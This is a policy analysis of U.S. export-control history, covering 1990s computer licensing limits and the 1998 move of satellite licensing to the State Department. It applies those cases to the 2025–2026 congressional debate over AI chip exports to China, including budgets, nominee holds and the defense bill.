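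The report also said that computers below the new limits were uncontrollable because they were so widely available, but it did not define either term. The new license limit was based on computers with eight Intel processors. An industry study expected companies to sell fewer than 200,000 of these in 2000, and customers had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors. Both facts suggested that the government could still control these computers.

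The August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses at or below the new limit. It also omitted the fact that clusters had passed that limit, which was odd because clusters were probably the best argument for raising it. GAO observed that including them would have shown that the control system was ineffective. The January 2001 rule did cite clusters, but GAO still found that increase inadequately justified.

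The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, relied on a forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada reported that by August 2002 only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine.

Shortening the wait also left Congress little or no time to consider GAO's findings before an increase took effect. Under the 180-day rule, GAO published its reviews of the July 1999 and August 2000 reports at least ten weeks before the new notice limits took effect. Under the 60-day rule, it testified about the January 2001 increase five days before it took effect, and it published its review of the 2002 increase five months too late. Even when Congress had GAO's findings in time, it did not block any of the increases.

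### How the notices ended

The notice requirement covered computers that were faster than the notice limit but not fast enough to need a license. On March 20, 2001, both limits stood at 85,000 MTOPS, so the requirement no longer covered any computers. Congress had also tied the required checks to the notice limit in 1999, so Commerce had far fewer computers to visit.

The law remained in force. In May 2003 the House rejected a proposal to repeal it by 217 votes to 207. In 2017 President Trump delegated to the Commerce Secretary the duty to report new limits, and the five sections still appear in the U.S. Code. But the committees no longer had a broad view of the trade. Commerce approved only 22 licenses for fast computers going to Tier 3 countries in fiscal year 2001, according to its report chapter *High Performance Computers* (2002).

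### How AI chip controls compare

The ten-day notice to government agencies affected more exports than the six-month notice to Congress because an objection from an agency such as Defense automatically meant the exporter needed a license. A committee that objected to a higher limit still needed Congress to pass a law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave committees in much the same position, and GAO could not do a review like those of 1999 and 2000 in 30 days.

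The bill's fixed limits could quickly become outdated. The June 2026 text of Mast's bill would freeze the ceiling for licensable chips for at least two years. In the late 1990s, personal computers that exceeded the computer law's limit were on sale less than two years after it was signed. The bill's exemption for gaming and similar chips reduces that risk, but a buyer might link large numbers of exempt chips, as buyers once linked ordinary computers.

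Current AI chip rules handle two of the old problems better. They measure memory bandwidth, which MTOPS did not, as well as processing speed. Because each H200 license sets a quantity, BIS can also limit how many chips a buyer can acquire and link together. The 1997 law set no quantity limit on computers below its threshold.

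## What happened when Congress moved satellite licensing to the State Department?

The 1997 computer law left the Commerce Department in charge of licensing, but in October 1998 Congress took commercial satellites away from the department. It ordered the government to move them to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and other military goods, because American companies had helped China find out why its rockets were failing. Launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets soon stopped. American manufacturers also lost orders elsewhere, though the new rules were only one possible cause. Congress did not restore the president's power to take satellites off the list until 2013, and even then it banned their export to China.

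### American satellites on Chinese rockets

In September 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that it would license US-built satellites for launch from China. The US government had stopped ordering ordinary rockets because it expected the space shuttle to replace them. Launch sites were overbooked, and a launch in the United States cost two to four times as much as one in Russia or China, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). China launched its first foreign satellite, built by the American company Hughes, in April 1990.

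By then Congress had suspended such exports in response to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A president could waive the suspension by reporting that a sale was in the national interest. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

China had developed its Long March rockets from its long-range missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable might improve the missiles too. An American company therefore needed a State Department license to help China with a rocket, even when the Commerce Department had licensed the satellite it carried.

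On January 26, 1995, a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a Hughes satellite. Hughes concluded that the fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite, had collapsed in high winds. Its engineers met with Chinese engineers over several months and showed them flaws in how they calculated the stresses on the rocket. A Commerce official approved the release of Hughes's findings without consulting State or Defense. The Cox Committee reported that he told congressional investigators he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite and acknowledged his mistake.

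On February 15, 1996, another Long March rocket crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after launch, destroying a nearby village and the Intelsat 708 satellite, which Space Systems/Loral had built. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. China's engineers blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. Insurers wanted an outside opinion, so the state-owned launch company, China Great Wall, asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead a review with engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies.

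The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May. They noticed that the Chinese explanation didn't fit the data the rocket had transmitted, and they suggested two other places to look. Chinese engineers ran tests, dropped their first theory and found the fault in one of those places. Loral had no license for the review. According to the Cox Committee, a Loral engineer faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on May 7, and a Defense Department analyst learned about it a week later from a trade newspaper article.

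### The 1996 move to Commerce

The Commerce Department had licensed some communications satellites since 1992. The State Department still licensed those with certain military features, such as the ability to resist jamming or restart their motors in orbit, according to The Space Review. In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that his department would keep control of these satellites. The White House reopened the question in March 1996, when Tyson (1996), in the memo *Export Control Reform*, asked President Clinton whether communications satellites should count as munitions or dual-use goods. Clinton chose dual-use, overruling Christopher, and the change took effect that November.

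The dates don't support the connection critics later drew between this decision and the help that China had received. Hughes finished its investigation in August 1995. Loral's review took place six months before the new rules took effect and needed a State Department license under both the old and new rules.

The earlier, partial move of 1992 is easier to criticize because it created the divided authority that confused the Commerce official in 1995. It also left three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 without Defense Department monitors, because monitoring depended on a State Department license. But the executive branch fixed this itself after 1996 by requiring monitors for satellites that Commerce licensed.

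### Congress acts before its investigators report

The chairman of the House National Security Committee asked GAO to study the 1996 decision before it became a scandal, and GAO reported in January 1997, according to its later testimony (GAO, 1998). Congress did not reverse the decision until after April 1998, when the New York Times revealed that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. The newspaper also reported that Clinton had waived sanctions in February for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8. Justice Department officials had warned that a waiver could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, although a Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton.

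On May 20, 1998, the House voted 364 to 54 to add a ban on satellite exports to China to its annual defense bill. The bill would also return satellite licensing to the State Department. On June 18, the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee, known as the Cox Committee after its Republican chairman, Christopher Cox. House and Senate negotiators dropped the export ban in September but kept the licensing transfer. Clinton signed the bill on October 17, saying he "strongly opposed" the transfer.

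The Cox Committee approved its classified report on December 30, 1998, ten weeks after the law moving satellite licensing to the State Department had settled the main question before it. The State Department (1999) put communications satellites back on the Munitions List effective March 15, 1999. The public could not read the committee's evidence until May 25.

Congressional committees held about 20 hearings on satellite exports to China between April and September 1998, so Johnston and colleagues overstated the case when they complained that Congress had passed the transfer without committee hearings or floor debate. But Congress did choose the transfer before its best-equipped investigators had finished their work.

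The White House then tried to soften the law. Clinton told agencies to carry it out "in a manner consistent with current dual-use export license processing", and his staff reportedly drafted an order that might have let Commerce appeal State's decisions. On December 9 the chairmen of six House and Senate committees sent him a letter warning him not to violate the law. The plan that the State Department sent to Congress in January let Commerce comment on applications but not block them. Without the chairmen's letter, moving licensing to State might have achieved much less.

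### How the Cox Committee worked

The House gave the committee $2.5 million and powers that few committees have. The committee could order depositions in the United States and abroad, and inspect tax returns from 1988 to 1998. Cox could issue subpoenas after consulting the senior Democrat, Norm Dicks. According to Stathis's *Transfer of Missile and Satellite Technology to China* (1998), the committee could also start a process for publishing classified information over the President's objection.

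The House Select Committee, made up of five Republicans and four Democrats, had about six months to do its work. In that time its staff interviewed more than 150 people and reviewed over 500,000 pages, according to the committee's *Appendices* (1999). The committee issued 21 subpoenas for testimony and granted immunity four times.

The executive branch still hindered the committee's investigation. A CIA analyst said he had learned in 1995 that Hughes was passing technical data to China. When the committee asked the CIA which Hughes employees the analyst had spoken to, the agency told Hughes that those employees might be questioned and what they would probably be asked. The CIA called this a courtesy. The Defense Department refused to let investigators interview export control staff about management problems without an official observer present.

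The Justice Department's criminal investigation caused further delay. Justice officials objected to interviews with potential witnesses, and other departments held back documents they had already given to prosecutors. Loral's lawyers refused to discuss anything they had learned after the first grand jury subpoenas. Committees examining Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, now a Justice Department case, could face the same problem.

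### What it found

The committee concluded unanimously that Loral and Hughes had "deliberately acted without the legally required license" in 1996. It found that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help with future missiles. In a 1998 review, several government agencies were most concerned that Chinese engineers had watched Western experts diagnose a failure and could apply the same methods to other rockets and missiles.

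The committee also found that Motorola had not taught China to design a device for releasing two satellites from one rocket. Critics had feared that this knowledge would help China put several warheads on one missile. The committee concluded that the crash had probably destroyed the encryption equipment aboard Intelsat 708.

The Cox Committee made 38 recommendations, most of them about tightening export controls. It endorsed the transfer of satellite licensing that Congress had already made and asked for enough State Department staff to process licenses promptly. It also wanted to give Defense and State more say in export licensing generally, with longer reviews and decisions by consensus. The White House responded that these changes would let mid-level officials block an application indefinitely.

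### Did the help matter to China's missiles?

John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, accepted that China's rockets and missiles might have become more reliable. But he wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee had found no gain in range, payload or accuracy. He had objected that parts of the report, mainly those on nuclear espionage, were exaggerated.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999) found no evidence that China had put American technology into the long-range missiles it had already deployed. The committee thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more, but it still concluded that information from the launches would let China improve its missiles. Senators approved the report 16 to 1.

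Johnston and colleagues, a group of scholars and weapons experts working with Stanford University, were more skeptical. In their chapter on satellites, Lewis Franklin, a former intelligence specialist on Chinese missiles, argued that the large satellite fairing posed engineering problems that a missile with a simple nose would not have, and that a guidance unit for a satellite rocket was unlikely to suit a truck-mounted missile. He also thought it unclear whether the law had required the companies to get another license. The scholars agreed with the committee on one important point, that the example of rigorous fault analysis might help Chinese missile designers.

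China reported 27 successful space launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, after losing rockets in 1992, 1995 and 1996. This fits the claim that American advice improved reliability, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that advice, because China's own engineers were working on the same problems.

The skeptics' legal argument has proved weaker. The Cox Committee reported that Loral knew from the start that it had no license for the review. All the companies later paid to settle State Department charges, though the Justice Department ended its investigations of Loral and Hughes in early 2002 without criminal charges.

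| Company | Settled | Civil fine | Spending on compliance | Main conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | $8 million | $5 million | Sharing an assessment of a Chinese satellite motor |
| Loral | January 2002 | $14 million | $6 million | The 1996 crash review |
| Hughes and Boeing | March 2003 | $20 million | $12 million | Crash investigations in 1995 and 1996, and other projects |

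Boeing had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. Loral settled without admitting the charges, while Hughes and Boeing acknowledged "the nature and seriousness" of theirs. The penalties were modest for companies of this size; Loral's Chinasat-8 contract alone was worth $200 million.

### What changed for an exporter

In the summer of 1998, a company like Loral would have applied to the Commerce Department for a license to launch a satellite from China. A year later, the State and Defense Departments made the decision. Under the State Department's plan, they would decide "solely on the basis of national security and foreign policy", so commercial benefits no longer counted.

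Loral also had to meet new conditions in Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* (1998). It needed one plan for protecting its technology, approved by the Defense Secretary, and another for encryption, approved by the head of the National Security Agency. It had to notify the Defense Department before every meeting with the Chinese launch company. Defense staff would monitor everything from technical discussions to the return of equipment, at Loral's expense. If the rocket failed, Loral would need a separate State Department license to help find out why.

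These conditions addressed what had gone wrong in 1995 and 1996 much more directly than the transfer did, and Congress could have attached most of them to Commerce licenses. The conditions applied to launches abroad, with an exception for NATO members and other major allies, whereas the transfer covered every commercial satellite regardless of buyer or launch site.

Satellite exports to allies were therefore still subject to the Munitions List. Johnston and colleagues wrote in December 1999 that the State Department was restricting allies as tightly as other countries, despite the law's exception for them, and could not process applications on a predictable schedule. Universities that built small research satellites had to register as munitions exporters and get a license before holding even preliminary scientific talks with foreign partners.

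### The extra steps for China

A satellite sale involving China also required the executive branch to report to Congress several times.

| Step | Timing | What Congress received |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions | Before the export | A finding that the sale served the national interest, with details on 13 subjects |
| Missile technology certification | At least 15 days before the export | A presidential statement that it would not harm the US launch industry or measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets |
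| Arms sale notice, for large contracts | At least 30 days before the license | The same kind of notice as for a commercial weapons sale |
| License notice for a foreign launch | When the department issued the license | Confirmation that it had done so |

The waiver requirement dated from 1990, but Congress added the 13 subjects in 1998. They included the satellite's military features, the number of Americans needed at the launch site, and the jobs that each state would gain or lose. Many had more to do with trade than security, even though the law declared that business interests must not come before national security.

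The certification requirement did not block every export. In May 1999, Clinton signed a certification for satellite fuel and equipment that Motorola's Iridium project needed for launches in China. But the State Department never approved the agreement Loral needed to work with China on Chinasat-8. Loral had expected to launch the satellite in May 1999, and the department returned its application without a decision in January 2001.

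The transfer was only one reason that satellite sales to China ended. In February 1999, while Commerce was still in charge of licensing, the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system because China's army might use it. Commerce had favored the sale but Defense and State had objected, so the old procedure could block an export that Commerce supported. In September 2001, the State Department imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for sending missile technology to Pakistan. Those sanctions blocked satellite exports to China for two years, and new ones in 2003 extended the ban. President George W. Bush could have waived the 2001 sanctions but did not. Four Republican senators had urged him that July not to approve any more satellites for China.

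Some Chinese-linked buyers kept their American suppliers by changing rockets. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company partly owned by a Chinese state enterprise, ordered a satellite from Hughes in 2000 and had it launched from Florida in 2003. Another Hong Kong company, APT, had planned to launch a Loral satellite from China but arranged a launch with a California-based company instead.

### Did the law cost American companies their market?

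In February 2001 the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, told members of Congress that the State Department's rules had cost California's manufacturers $1.2 billion in potential revenue. It said the American share of all American and European orders for large communications satellites had fallen from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. American companies won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000. The percentages imply that European orders rose from about 6 to 16.

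The worldwide slump in satellite demand can't have caused that drop, because the slump came later and total orders had grown slightly by 2000. But the comparison starts from a peak year, and the transfer took effect only in March 1999. The group was also lobbying to reverse the law. European manufacturers might have gained market share anyway.

GAO found in June 2001 that State and Commerce took about the same time to process export licenses. Supporters of the transfer cited this as evidence that the State Department was not the problem. The finding weakens the complaint about delay, but processing times do not reflect customers who avoided American satellites because they did not want to depend on an American license.

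After 2000, falling demand caused much of the damage to the satellite industry. Commercial launches worldwide dropped from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001 and recovered only to 24 in 2002, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Boeing reported too much capacity and too few orders for both satellites and rockets. China's commercial launches fell from four in 1998 to none from 2000 through 2002.

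The clearest sign that the rules themselves changed buyers' behavior came from Europe, where the company that became Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without controlled American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". ITAR stands for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for items on the Munitions List. The rules still apply to an American part after it is built into a foreign product, so a European satellite containing one needed American permission to go to a Chinese launch site. China launched satellites of the "ITAR-free" type for its own operators in 2005 and 2007. An American supplier later settled charges that involved sending controlled electronics to China and to the European program, so the satellites were not as free of American parts as advertised.

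China also began to build more of its own satellites. In 2002 the Chinese operator Sinosat planned to buy one based on a new Chinese design with imported parts, after an order for a French satellite appeared to fall through. China had wanted its own satellites long before 1999, so the American rules may only have given it another reason to hurry. Jensen Huang and David Sacks predict a similar response to limits on AI chip exports, but the satellite case only partly supports them. Buyers did look for other suppliers, but the rules also kept American engineers from helping China with its rockets, as Congress wanted.

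### Fourteen years to reverse it

Presidents can normally move goods between the State and Commerce lists by changing regulations. The 1998 law removed that power for satellites, so only Congress could reverse the transfer.

Members of Congress began trying almost at once to return satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. Representative Sam Gejdenson introduced a bill to do so in May 2000. In August 2001 the House International Relations Committee approved a similar proposal by Howard Berman, a Democrat, and Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, which left satellites for launch in China with the State Department. The House Armed Services Committee struck out the proposal the following March, and the full House never voted on it. By then, two House committees and the Senate had to agree before a satellite for Canada could return to Commerce's rules.

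The Obama administration finally got the law changed as part of a wider reform of export controls. By 2012 the Defense and State Departments had concluded that dual-use controls could protect most of what mattered while making sales to allies easier. The fiscal year 2013 defense bill returned the President's authority to move satellites off the Munitions List, except for exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to *Satellite Controls* (Liang, 2012). The President first had to tell Congress that removing an item was in the national security interest. SpaceNews described the China provision as effectively a ban.

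Obama signed the bill in early January 2013, just over 14 years after Clinton signed the original. Most of the new rules took effect in November 2014. A SpaceNews editorial on the repeal concluded that "it's far easier to break something than to turn around and fix it". The editorial blamed fear and haste, but the law's design also contributed, because it set no expiration date and gave the President no way to exempt allies or older technology from the list.

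### Could Congress do the same with AI chips?

None of the main chip bills of 2025 and 2026 would put AI chips on the Munitions List. Even the AI OVERWATCH Act leaves licensing with BIS.

Transferring chip licensing to the State Department would restrict sales to China far more than that bill would. The Tiananmen sanctions still suspend exports of Munitions List items to China, so the President would have to issue a waiver before Nvidia could sell Tencent an H200. Large orders would also go through arms sale review. The State Department's rules cover technical help as well as goods. If they had covered the H800, Nvidia's engineers would have needed permission to help DeepSeek.

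The burden would fall mostly on sales that Congress isn't trying to stop. A server maker in Taiwan or a cloud company in Germany would have to buy chips under munitions rules, which are stricter than the current ones, and would need American permission to resell its own products containing those chips. These customers would have fewer alternatives than satellite buyers had in 1999, when Europe had capable manufacturers. Switching from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't help, because both companies would have to follow the same rules. The lack of alternatives might protect American companies' market share for a while, but it would also give other governments a stronger reason to fund their own chips.

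Congress could avoid the worst of this by transferring licensing only for exports to China, or only for chips above a stated speed, and by setting an expiration date for the transfer. Alternatively, it could leave licensing at BIS and give the Defense Department a veto over sales to China. That would address the complaint that Commerce puts sales first, without making the State Department responsible for licensing a worldwide trade in chips.

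## Can Congress use budgets, nominations and the defense bill to change licensing?

Congress can press an administration on chip licensing by tying it to something the administration needs: money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the confirmation of its officials, or the annual defense bill. In October 1998, President Clinton signed a defense bill even though he opposed its transfer of satellite licensing to the State Department. By December 5, 2026, only the defense bill had come close to changing how BIS licenses AI chips for China. Congress had raised the bureau's budget, apparently without conditions on chip licensing, and no senator appears to have publicly blocked a BIS nominee over the issue.

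### How much money does BIS get?

Congress funds BIS through a yearly spending act that also covers the Justice Department, NASA and the rest of the Commerce Department. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, BIS received $235 million.

The administration had asked for a 59 percent increase in the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). House appropriators proposed the full increase, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days later, Senate appropriators approved a 10.5 percent increase, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was closer to the Senate's.

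| Step | Date | Amount for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 budget | March 2025 | $191 million |
| Request for 2026 | May 2025 | $303 million |
| House committee's bill | July 2025 | $303 million |
| Senate committee's bill | July 2025 | $211 million |
| Final act for 2026 | January 2026 | $235 million |
| Request for 2027 | Spring 2026 | $450 million |
| House committee's bill | May 2026 | $450 million |

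Congress gave most Commerce accounts more than the administration requested for fiscal year 2026, but it gave BIS $68 million less than requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The lower figure for BIS looks odd because so many members were complaining about weak export enforcement. The most likely explanation is that appropriators needed money to reverse the deep cuts the administration wanted in weather forecasting and laboratory research.

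Appropriators also had an early chance to restrict H200 sales. They released the final text of their fiscal 2026 bill on January 5, 2026, four weeks after President Trump announced the sales. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the White House endorsed the bill on January 7, the House passed it 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 on January 15. BIS's rule easing H200 exports took effect the same day.

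The administration requested 91.5 percent more for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Supporters of tighter chip controls liked the idea, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to approve it. The House committee did so in a bill that passed by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill also dealt with guns, abortion and diversity programs, so the close vote is poor evidence of opposition to the BIS increase. No final amount for 2027 appears to have become law by December 5.

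More money could pay for more inspections in China, although GAO found that most of BIS's new positions over the previous decade had gone to an office with no role in licensing. Cutting the budget would be a clumsy way to stop chip sales, because the same account pays for licensing officers and enforcement agents, and exporters of harmless goods would also wait longer for licenses.

### Could a spending bill forbid chip licenses?

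Congress can attach a condition, called a rider, to an agency's funding. For example, a rider could forbid BIS to spend money on approving H200 licenses for China. An official who ignored it would violate the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending that Congress has not authorized and makes knowing and willful violations a crime. Nvidia would still need a license to export the chips, so it could not ship them while BIS did nothing.

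Under House rules, members may generally use a spending bill to deny money for a purpose, but not to give an agency new duties unless the House waives the rule, which it often does. A rider could therefore stop H200 approvals more easily than it could make BIS write the certifications in the AI OVERWATCH Act. A rider that let BIS issue a license only with a committee's consent would have a bigger problem, because the Supreme Court held that kind of arrangement unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*.

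Most riders expire with the fiscal year, so opponents of chip sales would have to win again every year, but Congress often renews existing riders. In 1992 it barred the federal firearms bureau from spending money on applications by people with criminal convictions who wanted their gun rights back, and it kept renewing the ban for decades. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that applicants could not go to court over the bureau's failure to act. In 2025 the Justice Department got around the rider by taking responsibility for the applications away from the bureau.

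Commerce could try the same maneuver, since the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives licensing power to the Commerce Secretary and lets the department choose which office uses it. Congress could prevent this by applying the rider to every agency. The rider would also have to cover money from earlier years. The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), would let BIS keep $180 million until it is spent, and a later rider that covered only "this Act" would not reach that money. A ban on new approvals also would not cancel existing licenses, which normally last four years.

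Congress has previously used spending riders to loosen export licensing. For years, the spending act has barred agencies from requiring licenses for small shipments of certain gun parts to Canada. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of its latest bill, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, describes a condition that would tie the firearms bureau's money to faster processing of applications. The summary lists no comparable condition for chip licenses, and neither does the paragraph of the bill that funds BIS. The committee said it was increasing BIS's budget to "fully support President Trump's export control strategy", so it does not appear to have been using the money to bargain over licensing.

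Appropriators can also put instructions in the reports that accompany their bills. These are not legally binding, but officials usually follow them because the same committees will write the next budget. In its summary of the final 2026 act, the Senate Appropriations Committee described the BIS money as a way to "enhance enforcement of export controls". Any administration could accept that purpose and continue to license H200s.

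### Holding up a nominee

The Senate confirms the under secretary who runs BIS and the assistant secretaries below him. To save time, it has traditionally confirmed many lower-level officials by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. A senator places a "hold" on a nominee by warning their party's leaders that they would refuse consent.

The majority leader can bring up a nomination despite a hold, but the Senate must vote to end debate and wait before it votes on the nominee. A hold therefore takes up the Senate's time without defeating a nominee who has majority support. Republicans weakened holds in the fall of 2025 by changing Senate procedure so that a majority could confirm lower-level nominees in large groups.

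In 2021 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, used a hold to delay Gina Raimondo's confirmation as President Biden's Commerce Secretary, demanding that the administration promise to keep Huawei on the Entity List. Raimondo had written that she knew of no reason to remove the companies on the list, but she had not committed to keeping them there. The Senate confirmed her 84 to 15. Huawei stayed on the list, but there is little sign that the administration had planned to remove it.

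Republican senators Chuck Grassley and John Curtis got a clearer result in August 2025, after holding up Treasury nominees while the department decided which wind and solar projects could still claim expiring tax credits. Treasury tightened the rules but kept a four-year period for finishing projects, and Grassley said the result reflected some of Congress's concerns. The senators' demand concerned a decision that the nominees' own department had not yet made. A senator who wanted BIS to reject a pending H200 application would be in a similar position.

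A broader hold in 2026 had achieved less as of the latest reports. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, blocked "any and all" nominees over a Biden-era wetlands rule that he said harmed landowners in his state. Dozens of nominees were still waiting on October 1, although the Senate had just confirmed a labor secretary, according to News From The States' *Outraged over 'illegal' wetlands rule, a GOP senator blocks dozens* (2026). Republican leaders may have been reluctant to override one of their own members, and they would probably be less patient with a Democrat such as Elizabeth Warren.

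Senators had a chance to bargain over chip licenses in July 2026, when the Banking Committee considered Abby Warren for assistant secretary for export administration. The assistant secretary oversees licensing and chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026) reported that at her hearing the nominee promised to work closely with Congress and to keep American technology from helping adversaries' armed forces.

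Those promises did not commit Abby Warren to rejecting any particular sale. BIS had already approved the sales that Mast would disclose in November, and a senator could have demanded the reasons for those approvals before allowing a quick vote. But a hold could not have affected Kessler, whom the Senate had already confirmed. Blocking Warren would have left her post to someone who had made no promises to the Senate.

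### Why chip bills end up in the defense bill

A standalone bill on chip exports needs floor time in both chambers, which most bills never get, but the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) has passed every year for more than half a century. ECRA became law as part of the fiscal year 2019 NDAA. A president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill, so opponents try to remove provisions before the bill reaches the president.

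The House and Senate write separate versions of the defense bill, and senior members of the armed services committees usually negotiate the final text in private. They normally seek agreement from the committees responsible for provisions on other subjects, so chip provisions depend on the leaders of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, as well as on party leaders. A company that persuades one of these leaders can get a provision dropped without any member having to vote against it in public.

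Nvidia benefited from this process in 2025. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2026 included Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which favored American chip buyers. Senators passed the bill 77 to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Nvidia then lobbied, with White House support, to remove the act from the bill, Faisal wrote. The company argued that its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips.

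The technology industry was divided. Microsoft supported the proposal, and Amazon reportedly did too. Both buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips for their data centers and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. But the White House sided with Nvidia, and the negotiators left the proposal out. The House passed the final bill in the second week of December 2025, the week Trump announced the H200 sales.

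The certification about American orders in BIS's January rule gave Banks part of what he wanted. But BIS can rewrite that rule at any time, whereas it would have needed Congress to change the GAIN AI Act if the act had become law.

### The second attempt, in 2026

Supporters of chip controls worked more closely with the administration the next time. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips. Its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and "industry feedback", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He and Moolenaar also presented it as a way to carry out Trump's AI plan.

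In July senators moved to add that bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. They used a proposed manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for the Senate to adopt together. Mollenkamp reported that the package included a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, and security mechanisms to help officials verify whether other chips had been diverted there.

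The package moved slowly. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. The manager's amendment was still a proposal on November 12. While Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the chip provisions, Senator Warren asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not take part in the negotiations, according to Mills.

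The reports about Huang and Megaspeed in November made Nvidia a much less useful ally for Republicans. Many signaled support for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing at which Huang testified, Tim Scott gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Scott could probably have kept the provisions out of the bill by refusing.

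Nvidia also had less to lose than a year earlier. It had stopped shipping H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there. On November 30 it announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. This would give it a head start on the Chip Security Act, which would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. At the hearing Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, and was now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

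The makers of chipmaking equipment appear to have won the largest concession. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Faisal reported that, after negotiations, the companies would instead need American permission. The change matters to ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and to Chinese factories that depend on machines they already own. It would also give the executive branch another set of permissions to grant or refuse, a kind of discretion that many supporters of the bill distrust. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls.

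The 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips would end around the middle of 2028 if the bill became law in December 2026. Trump would still be in office and could then allow the sales, unless Congress extended the ban.

House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures but had not released the final text by December 5. On December 4, Mast and Moolenaar said Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end ...", according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and both men's chairmanships end then too.

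The White House could still ask Republican leaders to drop the provisions before they release the text, as it did in 2025. Once both chambers pass the bill, Trump could stop the provisions only by vetoing the whole bill. When he vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, Congress overrode him 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, whereas it has never overridden a veto of a resolution against an arms sale.
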